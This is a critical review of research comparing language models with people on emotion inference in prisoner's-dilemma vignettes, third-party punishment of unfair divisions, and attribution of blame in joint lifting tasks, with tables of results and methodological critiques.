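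After describing the outcome, each vignette can include a statement that the main character thinks it was fair or unfair, and another that he holds himself, the other person or both responsible. Either statement can be left out, so there are three options for fairness and four for accountability. Combined with four outcomes, three stories and three paraphrases, these give 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 vignettes.

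Each model chose which of six emotions the main character would most likely feel: happiness, pride, relief, anger, disappointment or regret. It then rated the strength of all six on three-point scales, such as "not angry", "slightly angry" and "very angry". Gemma 7B's choice matched the answer key in 57.9% of the 432 vignettes, o3-mini's in 55.6%, Mistral 7B's in 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's in 52.0%. Gemma's lead over o3-mini was about ten vignettes, which is too small to need an explanation, though Yeo and Jaidka suggest that Gemma came first because o3-mini specialises in logical problems.

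The more serious question is what a score of 52% or 58% means. No people answered these vignettes. The key comes from appraisal theory and earlier research, and it lists the outcomes that fit each emotion. Rearranged by outcome, it can be set beside the human predictions for Split or Steal:

| Outcome | Emotions in the answer key | What people expected more of |
|---|---|---|
| CC | joy, relief, regret | relief and gratitude (than after DC) |
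| CD | anger, disappointment, regret | envy and contempt (than after DD) |
| DC | joy, pride | guilt (than after CC) |
| DD | disappointment | regret and guilt (than after CD) |

The answer key lists several emotions for most outcomes. If any listed emotion counts as correct, random guessing will score 37.5%, compared with 17% if only one of the six options were correct. A model could also score 100% without taking betrayal into account, by answering "happy" whenever the main character gained something and "disappointment" whenever he didn't. If only one emotion counts as correct for each vignette, a model can lose marks for giving an emotion that the key lists. The fairness and accountability statements could decide between the listed emotions, but the published key doesn't mention them. All this makes it hard to tell how well the models did, even by the standard of the theory.

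The key lists joy and pride after DC, which suits a contestant who has just won $10,000 but may not suit Kelvin in the relationship story. He and Brenda hoped to get married, so if he ghosts her while she commits, he keeps his options open but loses the marriage. It isn't clear that he prefers this to mutual commitment, and if he doesn't, the story isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

### Regret when stealing would have paid nothing

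The key lists regret after CC and CD but not after DD. Regret normally involves comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. John has a financial reason for regret after CC, because he could have taken the whole $10,000, but not after CD, because stealing would also have paid nothing.

He might still regret having split. By stealing he would have stopped Bill from getting the money, which matters to him if he hates to end up behind. He might also feel foolish for having trusted Bill. But these reasons depend on what John cares about, and the vignette doesn't tell us. A model that expects him to feel disappointment and no regret isn't obviously making a mistake. In the version with $1 for mutual stealing, regret would be easier to justify, because John's choice would have cost him a dollar. (A dollar may not be much to regret, but the same structure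 with larger sums would give him a real reason.)

People expected more regret after DD than after CD, even though splitting would also have paid the player nothing in DD. Reputation is a likely explanation, since the player could have split at no cost to himself, but instead the audience watched him try to steal and fail. A model that answers "regret" after DD would match the human pattern but lose a mark. Anyone who reuses these vignettes should give them to people first and score the models against those people's answers.

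### Anger and unfairness

The ratings are more informative than the accuracies, because a researcher can compare them across vignettes without an answer key. Anger ratings tended to be higher after CD than after the other outcomes, as one would expect. But when the vignette said the main character found the outcome unfair, some models, notably Gemma, rated anger high whatever the outcome. In most analyses, the effect of the fairness statement depended on the outcome, while the accountability statement had little effect.

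Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as the fast, associative thinking that psychologists call System 1. On their account, the models connect unfairness with anger and neglect the rest of the story. However, if John is described as finding the outcome unfair, appraisal theory gives a reason to expect anger, even after an outcome that would not make most people angry. After DD, John may resent Bill for breaking his promise, even though John broke his own. After CC, he may think he deserved more than half. These would be strange reactions, but the model has to make sense of John finding the outcome unfair.

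This defence doesn't work for DC. In Yeo and Jaidka's account of the theory, people get angry when an event blocks their goals, seems unjust and is someone else's doing. After DC, John has stolen $10,000 from Bill, who kept his word. If John thinks this unfair, he presumably means unfair to Bill, and guilt would make more sense than anger. Guilt wasn't among the six emotions, and the vignette doesn't specify for whom the outcome was unfair. Still, a model that rates John "very angry" here is probably relying too heavily on the association between unfairness and anger. Confirming this would require knowing how many people make the same mistake when they read the same sentence.

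The small effect of accountability is harder to excuse, because anger ratings had plenty of room to fall when the vignette said that John held himself mainly responsible. That sentence distinguishes regret at having trusted Bill from anger at him, so it should change the emotions a model predicts. Saying that John blames Bill adds little after CD, since the reader already knows that Bill broke the promise, and a model that has rated John "very angry" without that sentence cannot give a higher rating.

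### Working back from the emotion

In the backward task, the story tells the model how the main character felt, for example that John felt very angry, but not what the players chose. The model picks one of the four outcomes and then answers questions about responsibility, fairness and goals. The task has 150 prompts, divided equally among the three stories already described and two more, about climate and cybersecurity. The models generally chose CD whether the emotion was anger, disappointment or regret. This was clearest for o3-mini and Gemma. They rarely chose DD.

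Yeo and Jaidka's key lists CD for all three emotions, so a model that answers CD every time makes no mistake by that key. They nevertheless conclude that the models confuse similar emotions. Answering CD every time doesn't show that a model can tell the three apart, but the question didn't require that.

The neglect of DD is more surprising. Contestants on *Golden Balls* split 53% of the time. If both players choose independently at that rate, a player will end up in CD about 25% of the time and in DD about 22%. An onlooker who hears that John is disappointed should therefore consider both outcomes plausible, and one who hears that he feels regret might even favour DD. In the models' favour, John and Bill have promised each other to split, which makes it less likely that both stole. The question also allows only one answer, so a model that rates CD slightly more likely than DD may choose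 CD nearly every time.

The models did better at inferring whether the outcome had met the character's goals. For o3-mini, the average rating differed by 2 points between joy and anger, the largest difference possible on a three-point scale. The models were worse at inferring who was responsible. Llama's answers did not differ significantly between the six emotions. The other models' answers did differ, but did not reliably fit the emotion. The questionnaire may partly explain this. As printed in the paper, the question about the character's own responsibility lets the model answer "mainly", "slightly" or "very" responsible, but has no option for "not responsible".

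### Better results with other stories

Gandhi and colleagues got much more favourable results with their stories about characters such as Amy, the college applicant. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro alongside 567 people. Each backward question offered two possibilities for whichever fact was missing, so guessing would be right half the time.

When the missing fact was the outcome, GPT-4 Turbo gave the majority's answer 81% of the time in stories about goals and control, compared with 92% for participants. In stories about safety and expectation, it gave the majority's answer 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants. When the missing fact was whether the character felt in control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the majority's answer 87% of the time, compared with 73% for participants. When it had to infer whether the character felt safe, the figures were 61%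 for the model and 70% for participants.

Feeling in control is close to feeling responsible. If Amy believes she could have influenced the college's decision, she has some reason to blame herself when it rejects her. Yet these models could infer control, while the models in the dilemma study had a lot of trouble with responsibility. One reason is that inferring control was an easier task. The model is told which college Amy wanted, that it rejected her and that she is frustrated, and only has to decide whether she thought she had any influence. The theory behind the stories links frustration with having influence and disappointment with having none, so the emotion indicates the answer. In the dilemma study, the model gets only the word "angry" or "regretful" and has to work out what both players chose as well as what the character thought about it.

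The two studies also had no models in common, and Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B are small, so we can't separate the effect of the models from that of the task. The prompts may have mattered too. Telling the models to reason step by step before they answered raised their agreement with people by 6.9 percentage points on average. For GPT-4 Turbo, it raised agreement about what a character wanted from 71% to 89%. A small model that has to answer immediately may therefore get wrong what it could have worked out by reasoning. But a lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini is a reasoning model and did no better than Gemma.

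Yeo and Jaidka's answer key comes from the theory, which may not match what people would answer. In Gandhi and colleagues' stories about safety and expectation, the emotion that most people chose was usually not the one the theory predicted. If the theory predicts people's answers about John and Bill equally badly, a model could agree with people quite often and still get a low score. Measuring how often models agree with people would require human answers to the 432 vignettes.

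The answer format is a less certain explanation. In stories about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, Hota and colleagues found that some models matched people less well when they picked a single emotion than when they rated how strong each emotion was. GPT-4.5's ratings accounted for 53% of the variation in people's ratings, but its choices accounted for only 7% of the variation in people's choices. Phi-4, a smaller model, did better with choices, which accounted for 55% of the variation, than with ratings, which accounted for 32%. So we can't assume that the models in the dilemma study understood more than their choices showed.

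### Whose point of view a model takes

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 200 very short stories. Other researchers had written each story to suggest one of twenty emotions without describing the character's reaction. In one story, a student does badly on a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the readings, and he then refuses to raise her grade. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 for happiness, 0.94 for sadness and 0.89 for anger. The correlation was only 0.67 for surprise, and GPT-4 rated surprise considerably higher than people did.

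These correlations are high, but they measure pattern agreement across stories that differ greatly. Almost any reader can see that a bereaved character is sadder than one who has won a prize. The outcomes CD and DD are much more alike, so a model could rank all 200 stories nearly as people do and still expect the same feelings after both.

The study also examined which appraisals went with each emotion. Both people and GPT-4 expected more anger when an event was unpleasant and when a person had caused it. People expected less anger when the character had caused the event herself, but this made no significant difference to GPT-4's ratings once the analysis accounted for the other appraisals. Similarly, the models' ratings of John's anger hardly changed when vignettes said that he held himself responsible. The two tests are too different for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that this weakness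 may not be limited to small models.

In a second experiment, Tak and Gratch used 1,200 accounts people had written of events in their own lives. The writers had rated their own appraisals, and five readers had then tried to guess them. On 20 of the 21 appraisals, GPT-4 agreed more closely with the average reader than with the writer. For example, on whether another person was responsible, its agreement was 0.75 with the readers and 0.59 with the writers, where 1 is perfect. The readers' agreement with the writers was little better than GPT-4's, at 0.60.

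GPT-4 therefore resembles an average onlooker, as a model should for most vignette tests. If John writes an account of the show and a friend asks GPT-4 how John felt about Bill, the answer will probably be close to what other readers would guess. But how close it is to what John actually felt depends on how accurate those readers' guesses would be.

### Sharper categories in newer models

The models in the dilemma experiments are all old now. Han and colleagues used models available in the first half of 2024, and the newest in Yeo and Jaidka's study is o3-mini. The evidence we have on newer models is about everyday events instead. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) compares 72 Americans with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

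The researchers gave people and models 270 descriptions of events that might happen to anyone and asked them to imagine experiencing each one. Each description ended by naming the emotion the reader had felt, such as guilt. The people and models then rated the event from 1 to 11 on seventeen appraisals, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it involved. The researchers wanted to know how much the appraisals varied between occasions of the same emotion and how much they differed between emotions.

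The models arranged the emotions in broadly the same way as people did, but separated them more sharply. For example, their appraisals of different occasions of guilt were more alike than people's, and differed more from their appraisals of other emotions. A simple statistical classifier that identified the emotion from the appraisals alone scored between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings and 0.26 with people's, where 1 is perfect. The ratings from GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash varied least within an emotion and separated the emotions most strongly, so greater general ability had not made the models more like people in this respect.

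On average, fewer than four people rated each event, and they agreed only modestly. At least part of their disagreement reflected consistent differences between people rather than noise. When the researchers split each person's events into two random halves, the person's differences from others in one half correlated at 0.66 with their differences in the other. People seem to have their own stable habits of appraisal, while a model gives something closer to a single standard appraisal. GPT-4's ratings in Tak and Gratch's experiment also tended to be nearer the ends of the scale than people's.

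Naming the emotion may have encouraged the models to give its textbook pattern. When the researchers left the name out, the models' categories became less sharp, though still sharper than people's. The models also identified an emotion other than the intended one 47% of the time. The intended emotion is again the one the writers had in mind, and many people might give some of the same answers as the models. The models' categories became even sharper when the researchers asked about someone else's experience instead of the reader's own. Questions about stories like John and Bill's are also about someone else's experience.

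*Too Categorical to be Human* does not include social dilemmas, so applying its findings to them is partly guesswork. Research it cites found that altering the appraisals represented inside a model changes the emotion the model infers, which suggests that models use appraisals rather than merely matching emotion words to situations. But they may use too few patterns of appraisal for each emotion. If a model's only pattern for anger is that something unfair has happened and another person is to blame, it will be right about most people whose partner has just taken $10,000 from them, but less accurate about a John who is furious with himself and doesn't blame Bill.

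## How models judge unfair divisions and whether they punish them

Suppose a member of the studio audience could pay $100 to take away the $10,000 that Bill won by stealing. John would still get nothing. In experiments many people pay, though a purely selfish spectator would keep the money. Economists and psychologists call this third-party punishment, which means giving up something of one's own to penalise someone who treated another person unfairly.

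The standard experiments come from Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). In one, a player divided money with a partner who had no say, and an observer could spend their own money to reduce what the divider kept. Almost two-thirds of observers punished unequal divisions, and they punished more when the partner got less. Observers also paid to punish defection in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Simon Gächter had found that people in a public goods game pay to punish group members who contribute little, but those punishers, unlike the observers, had lost money themselves.

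People punish partly out of anger. According to *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2021), intended harm provokes strong emotional reactions even in people it doesn't affect, and these reactions influence their decisions. People also punish less when punishing costs more. A model that treats unfairness as people do should therefore punish more as a division becomes more unfair and less as the cost rises.

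### One round of the game

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 Chinese-speaking adults with 4,068 "agents" from only four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played the game 1,017 times. Each time, it was given the age, gender and questionnaire scores of a different person from the main experiment and was told to forget that it was an AI.

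In each round, two players have earned 30 points together, and Player 1 decides how to divide them. For example, Player 1 might keep 18 and give Player 2 the other 12. An observer reports how pleasant or unpleasant this feels (valence) and how intense the feeling is (arousal), both from −100 to 100. The observer has 10 points and can either accept the division or, in this round, give up 4 points to punish Player 1. Accepting leaves Player 1, Player 2 and the observer with 18, 12 and 10 points, while punishing leaves them with 0, 12 and 6. The observer then reports valence and arousal again.

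The 60 rounds covered every combination of six divisions, from 15:15 to 20:10, and ten punishment costs, from 0 to 9 points, with a new pair of players in each round. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost a person only about one US cent.

The observer can't choose a mild penalty, and punishing never makes the two players more equal. After a 16:14 division they are 2 points apart, but punishment leaves them 14 apart. Even at 20:10, the gap stays at 10 points after punishment, with Player 1 now behind. Someone who only wanted the players to have similar amounts would never punish, so those who do must want to penalise Player 1. This also means a person can find 16:14 slightly unfair and still reasonably choose not to punish.

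### The jump at 16:14

The table shows how often people and models punished each division, averaged over the ten costs. The percentages are calculated from the regression coefficients that Liu and colleagues report.

| Division | People | GPT-3.5 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 10% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| 16:14 | 15% | 83% | 65% | 92% | 90% |
| 17:13 | 32% | 91% | 81% | 100% | 93% |
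| 18:12 | 44% | 92% | 85% | 100% | 94% |
| 19:11 | 52% | 95% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| 20:10 | 57% | 99% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

People punish a 16:14 division hardly more often than an equal one, then punish more as the division becomes more unequal. The two DeepSeek models' punishment rates jump at 16:14 and stay almost flat after that, which Liu and colleagues call a threshold-like response. o3-mini's rate also jumps but keeps rising, from 65% to 90%. GPT-3.5 punishes more than half of the equal divisions, which is hard to understand as a view about fairness.

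People punished in 35% of rounds, o3-mini in 68%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. A model that punished every unequal division and no equal one would punish in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83%, which is close to DeepSeek-V3's rate.

These rates are safer to use than the paper's odds ratios, at least for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 18.33 and an odds ratio of 8.4 for that model compared with people, but the odds ratio should be *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, or about 91 million. The two numbers agree for the other three models. The 91 million figure isn't informative either, because when a simple rule predicts nearly every choice, this kind of regression has no stable coefficient and the estimate becomes enormous.

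The jump may be partly due to the instructions, which said that giving Player 2 exactly 15 "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other divisions "are not absolutely fair". The models' behaviour changes at exactly that point. According to the researchers, people's on-screen instructions were analogous, so people probably read something similar and mostly ignored it at 16:14. The models may have a stricter view of fairness than people, or they may only be following the hint more closely. Running the game without that hint would help to distinguish these explanations.

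The smooth human curve is also an average over people, who may each have a sharp threshold. If one person punishes from 17:13 upwards and another only at 20:10, their average rises gradually. People's individual punishment rates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 3 for DeepSeek-V3's agents. This suggests that people's thresholds may differ, while a thousand copies of one model nearly all share the same one.

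DeepSeek-V3 apparently distinguishes a small unfairness from a larger one, although its choices alone don't show this because it punishes both. The experiment didn't ask how fair each division was, so valence is the closest thing to a fairness rating. DeepSeek-V3's valence fell steadily as unequal divisions got worse, with a standardised slope of 0.60, compared with 0.34 for people.

### How much the cost matters

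When the division was 20:10, people punished 84% of the time if punishing was free and 32% of the time if they had to give up 9 points to do it. DeepSeek-V3 punished almost every time in both cases, while DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 99% to 90%. GPT-3.5 tended to punish more when it had to give up more points. For a 16:14 division, its rate rose from 70% to 89%.

o3-mini fits the general description less well. At 20:10 its rate fell only from 100% to 82%, but at 16:14 it fell from 99% to 35%, a bigger drop than people's, which was from 39% to 9%. It seems to pay almost any price to punish a serious offence and to think twice about a slight one. People might well approve of that policy, even if they punish much less often.

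Whether the reasoning models are less sensitive to cost than people also depends on the scale. In percentage points, DeepSeek-R1 is clearly less sensitive. But the main regression measures effects in log-odds, where a fall from 99% to 90% is large because the odds of punishing drop from 99:1 to 9:1. On that scale, the effect of cost is −0.81 for people, −0.97 for DeepSeek-R1 and −1.01 for o3-mini, so both reasoning models respond slightly more than people do. The percentages seem to be the better guide to what an observer will do, but "reduced cost sensitivity" can safely be applied only to DeepSeek-V3.

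### What people and models said they felt

People reported mild feelings, with an average valence of 11 after an equal division and −4 after an unequal one. The averages were 19 and −52 for DeepSeek-R1, 31 and −30 for o3-mini, and 58 and −22 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 reported negative feelings after both kinds of division. People with a cent at stake and sixty rounds to complete may not feel very much, while a model playing a person produces the feeling a person would be expected to have.

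When divisions were unequal, both people and models punished more when they reported lower valence. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of cost, was −0.19 for people, −0.10 for GPT-3.5, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. Punishment was therefore much more closely related to reported feelings in every model except GPT-3.5 than it was in people. However, the calculation doesn't remove the effect of the division. A worse division makes both unpleasant feelings and punishment more likely, so the two would correlate somewhat even if neither influenced the other.

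People and models differ even more in the feelings they report after the choice. People's valence rose by about 18 points whether they punished or accepted, and the rise was less than one point larger when they punished. DeepSeek-R1's rose by 38 points when it accepted and by 70 when it punished. If the models are imitating a person who finds relief in punishing, they are exaggerating an effect that was barely detectable in these people.

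Liu and colleagues also estimated how much each consideration contributed to the choices. They trained a classifier to predict punishment from the unfairness of the division, the cost, valence and arousal, and then calculated each factor's share of the total contribution to its predictions. For people, unfairness accounted for 34%, cost for 31% and the two emotion ratings together for 35%. For o3-mini, the figures were 9%, 27% and 65%. This result is the main support for the paper's claim that models give more weight to emotion than to cost.

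Unfairness had a large effect on o3-mini's decisions despite its 9% share. The model almost never punished an equal division and usually punished unequal ones. Its valence ratings already reflect the division, so the classifier can get information about unfairness from them. The shares also depended on the personal profiles in the prompt. When the researchers removed the profiles, the share for cost rose to 44% and the share for emotion fell to 41%, so o3-mini then relied on cost more than people did. The profiles included scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice, which may have encouraged the model to respond as an emotional person would.

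### Whether the feeling drives the punishment

Correlations can't show whether emotion guides the choice, so Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking about emotions. Asking people to report their emotions roughly doubled the odds that they would punish. The increase was larger for GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than for people, and about the same for o3-mini.

In the human part of this experiment, 76 people played five rounds without reports, ten with them and five more without. They punished more once the reports began, and after the reports stopped they still punished more than at the start. That might be a lingering effect of emotion, or people might become harsher as a game goes on. To control for this and for any effect of clicking on a grid, the experiment had another 66 people solve sums such as 10 + 40 and click on the answers in an identical grid. Their punishment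 didn't change significantly. The emotion group punished more than the arithmetic group by 0.19 standard deviations, a small difference. It is also less certain than the reported *p*-value of 0.0004 suggests, because the test appears to treat 1,420 choices by 142 people as independent.

The paper reports the arithmetic control only for people, so we don't know whether the models punished more because they had reported an emotion or simply because they had written something before choosing.

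Liu and colleagues conclude that the models may have an intermediate emotional state that influences what they do. On this view, an unfair division puts the model into something like anger, and asking about that state strengthens its effect. But everything a language model writes affects what it writes next. After it writes that its valence is −52, accepting the division would be an odd continuation. The number could therefore cause the punishment even if no such state existed before the model wrote it. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, which fits this second explanation.

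It isn't clear why the experiment would rule out patterns inherited from training text, as the researchers argue it does. Stories in which people say they are furious and then retaliate must be common in that text, and asking a model to report its emotions could lead it to continue the same pattern.

Two details of the prompt weaken the emotional interpretation. People rated their reaction to the division before they learned the cost of punishing, but the models saw the division and the cost together, and gave both emotion reports and the choice in a single line. What they reported as a reaction to the division varied with the cost. The standardised slope of that reaction on cost was −0.23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.01 for people. Some of what DeepSeek-V3 reported as a feeling about Player 1 must therefore have come from the cost or from the decision it was about to make.

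The prompt also included an example of a correctly formatted answer. In the example, valence is −33, the observer punishes, and valence then rises to 24. The paper reports this same sequence as a finding. The models were free to write other numbers, but the example may have biased them towards this pattern.

In people, valence explained less of the effect of unfairness on punishment when punishing was expensive, but in the reasoning models it explained more. Liu and colleagues treat this reversal as a sign that models lack people's restraint, but it could also reflect how much the models' choices vary at each cost. When punishment is free, o3-mini punishes about 99% of unequal divisions, which leaves almost no variation for valence to explain. At a cost of 9 points, it punishes 35% of 16:14 divisions and 82% of 20:10 divisions, so valence has more variation to explain.

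Several experiments could separate a prior state from the effect of the written number:

- Replace the model's valence rating with a different number before it chooses. If it then punishes an equal division after "−60" and accepts 20:10 after "40", the written number is responsible. If its choices still follow the division, something else is.
- Ask for the choice first and the feelings afterwards. An effect of the written number should disappear, while a state that the division had already produced could still influence the choice.
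- Ask for a sum, or for a rating of something irrelevant, in place of the emotion report. If the model punishes just as much more, emotion has nothing to do with it.
- Look for internal activity that tracks unpleasantness before the model has written anything, and weaken it in the version that never mentions emotion. If the model then punishes less, that activity was contributing to the choice.

Liu and colleagues recommend studying the models' internal processes. A positive result would be good evidence for a state that works somewhat like anger, though not that the model feels angry. Until someone runs such tests, "emotion-guided" is too strong a description. The experiment does establish that asking a model to report an emotion can make it punish more. Adding a question about feelings to a questionnaire just before one about punishment may therefore change the answer about punishment.

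### The comparison with children

Liu and colleagues propose that models are following a path that parallels human development. They say that young children first respond to unfairness in an emotional, all-or-nothing way and later learn to weigh the costs. They place GPT-3.5 at the start of this path, DeepSeek-V3 further along and the reasoning models closest to adults.

The experiment included no children, so the parallel relies on other people's research about them. Four models from two companies are also very few for a path with three stages. The stages don't follow the order of release, since o3-mini came out in January 2025, two months before the version of DeepSeek-V3 that supposedly represents an earlier stage. GPT-3.5 punished half of the equal divisions and punished more when it cost more, which looks more like a model having trouble with the task than a young child with a crude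 sense of fairness.

DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini are also different systems that different companies trained in different ways, rather than one system that changed through experience, as a child does. The reasoning models may respond more to cost because they work through the payoffs before answering. Giving a single model more or less time to reason could test this. This explanation is simpler than the developmental comparison and makes all the same predictions.

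### Newer models in the same game

A year before *Outraged AI*, *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairMindSim, a simulation built on the same game. A 2026 revision tested ten newer models. The human comparison group appears to be the same 1,017 people, so the study covers more models without adding new data on human behaviour.

| Respondent | Share of rounds punished |
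|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| People | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 83% |

Not all language models punish more than people do. Three of the ten punish less, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come within about two percentage points of the human rate. But a similar overall rate doesn't imply a similar pattern of punishment. A model that punished every 19:11 and 20:10 division and no others would punish in exactly a third of the rounds, very close to the human rate and GPT-5's, without showing any of the gradual pattern seen in people.

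Lei and colleagues argue from these figures that models of middling ability punish rigidly, while the most capable ones learn restraint. They measure ability with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and find a rank correlation of −0.56 between scores and punishment. With ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. One of the scores also looks wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has exactly the same text-only score as GPT-5, 0.2632, although its overall score is only about half as high. And Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable model in the group, punishes less than half as often as people do, so its leniency is not very human-like.

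The four harshest models all come from DeepSeek or Qwen, so the developer's training choices could explain the pattern as well as ability does. But models from the same developer can behave differently. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the 60-round game with five models and 54 people in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. The small Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished anyone, while DeepSeek-V3 again punished nearly all unfair divisions whatever the cost. GPT-3.5 came close to the human pattern, reliably punishing unfair divisions and sparing fair ones. This is hard to reconcile with its erratic behaviour in *Outraged AI*, unless small differences in the prompt or the model version have large effects.

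FairMindSim also tries to explain how choices change over the 60 rounds. In its mathematical model, an observer's inclination to punish in round *j* is

Φ*ⱼ* = β₁ · belief*ⱼ*₋₁ · *E**ⱼ* + β₂ · *R**ⱼ*₋₁ − *C*

Here *E* is how badly the division violates the norm, *R* is what the observer has earned so far, and *C* is a fixed threshold. A higher Φ makes punishment more likely. After each choice, the observer's belief in the norm changes by η(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 for punishing and 0 for accepting, *p* is the formula's predicted probability of punishing, and η is the learning rate. Punishing when *p* is low therefore strengthens the observer's belief in the norm.

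Lei and colleagues report that this describes most language models well. But after they penalised the fuller version for its extra parameter, a version without the changing belief fit people and seven of the ten models slightly better. GPT-4.1 was the clearest exception. Most people and models seem to have applied a fairly stable rule throughout the sixty rounds, which makes it less likely that anger building up over the game explains the high punishment rates.

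### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who rejects a low offer therefore also pays to punish unfairness, but in this game the punisher is the one who was treated unfairly.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models play both proposer and responder with $10 at stake, and told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. Pairs of fair players always reached agreement, usually at once and on an equal split. Pairs of greedy players agreed 94% of the time, which is more surprising because, by the researchers' standard, a greedy proposer should ask for at least 70% of the money and a greedy responder should hold out for at least 60%. These demands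 can't both be met, so at least one player in each of these agreements must have settled for less than the standard.

According to a correction from October 2026, the models nearly always chose a strategy that fitted their assigned character, but those playing greedy or selfless characters still missed the shares expected of them. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models act moderately even when they play extreme characters. If so, a model's tendency towards fair shares could distort a simulation of selfish people.

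But no people played this version of the game. The researchers set the expected shares themselves, guided by earlier experiments, so a model that misses them might not differ from a greedy person. The game also allowed up to five rounds of offers, so a responder who rejects an offer before the last round may be bargaining for a better one rather than punishing the proposer. Comparing models' tolerance of unfair offers with people's would require giving both the same single offer, with no further offers if they refuse.

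## How models divide credit and blame between partners

In the punishment game, one player alone decides how to divide the money, so it is clear who produced the outcome. In many social dilemmas, several people produce the outcome together, and an onlooker has to judge how responsible each one is. Psychologists study this with a simpler task in which two people, say Ann and Ben, must lift a box together. Ann is strong but barely tries, Ben is weak but strains, and the box stays on the floor. People tend to blame Ann more, even if both pushed up with the same force.

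### Force, effort and unused strength

In the experiments, each contestant has a strength *S* between 1 and 10, which is the greatest force they can produce. Their actual effort *E* is the fraction of that strength they use, and their force is *F* = *E* × *S*. The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight, *W*. Counterfactual effort is the effort a contestant could have made instead. An onlooker can ask whether it would have changed the result.

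Suppose Ann has a strength of 10 and an effort of 30%, while Ben has a strength of 4 and an effort of 75%. Each produces a force of 3. The box weighs 8, so they fall short by 2. Ann's probability of changing this result is the share of effort levels above her own, from 31% to 100%, at which the pair would have succeeded. With Ben still lifting 3, Ann has to lift 5, which she does at every level from 50% up. That is 51 of the 70 levels, so her probability is 0.73. Ben would also have to lift 5, but his strength is only 4, so his probability is 0.

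*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compares seven formulas for turning these quantities into judgements. In the table, *P* is a contestant's probability of changing the result and *Q* is the partner's.

| Formula | Blame after a failure | Credit after a success | Ann's blame | Ben's blame | Ann's share |
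|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 − *F* | *F* | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Strength | *S* | *S* | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Effort | 1 − *E* | *E* | 0.70 | 0.25 | 74% |
| Own counterfactual | *P* | *P* | 0.73 | 0 | 100% |
| Partner's counterfactual | 1 − *Q* | 1 − *Q* | 1 | 0.27 | 79% |
| Both counterfactuals | average of the two above | average of the two above | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Ensemble | average of effort and both counterfactuals | average of effort and both counterfactuals | 0.78 | 0.19 | 80% |

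Only the force formula assigns Ann and Ben equal blame. The partner's counterfactual, perhaps the least obvious of the seven, reduces Ben's blame because Ann could easily have saved the lift, and leaves Ann with full blame because Ben could not have saved it. The shares in the last column are only for comparison. Participants rated each contestant's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 10, so they could blame both heavily or neither.

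In these studies, "blame" means responsibility for a failure and "credit" means responsibility for a success. This is a looser sense of "blame" than moral criticism that takes excuses into account. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks models about responsibility and blame separately, but the lifting stories mention no excuses, so the two should mostly go together.

### How people judge the lifts

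*Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 717 people, in which an ensemble formula combining actual and counterfactual effort best described people's judgements of responsibility. A further sample of 99 people gave the same result. In the human data that Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues used for comparison, the ensemble formula correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 after failures and 0.90 after successes.

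Force alone doesn't explain how people divided credit and blame. In each of 55 scenarios, the two contestants had the same strength, the same effort or the same force. When they tried equally hard, people gave them similar blame or credit, even though the stronger one had lifted more. When they produced the same force, people gave more blame to the stronger contestant, who had tried less, and more credit to the weaker one, who had tried more.

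People hand out rewards a little differently. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2025), 360 participants gave contestants bonuses after the same kind of lift, and the bonuses depended only on actual effort. The effort formula correlated with them at 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes. The researchers suggest that people judge responsibility by looking back at what caused the result, but give bonuses to encourage others to keep trying. If so, an onlooker might blame Ann partly because she could have saved the lift, but consider only how little she tried when deciding on her bonus.

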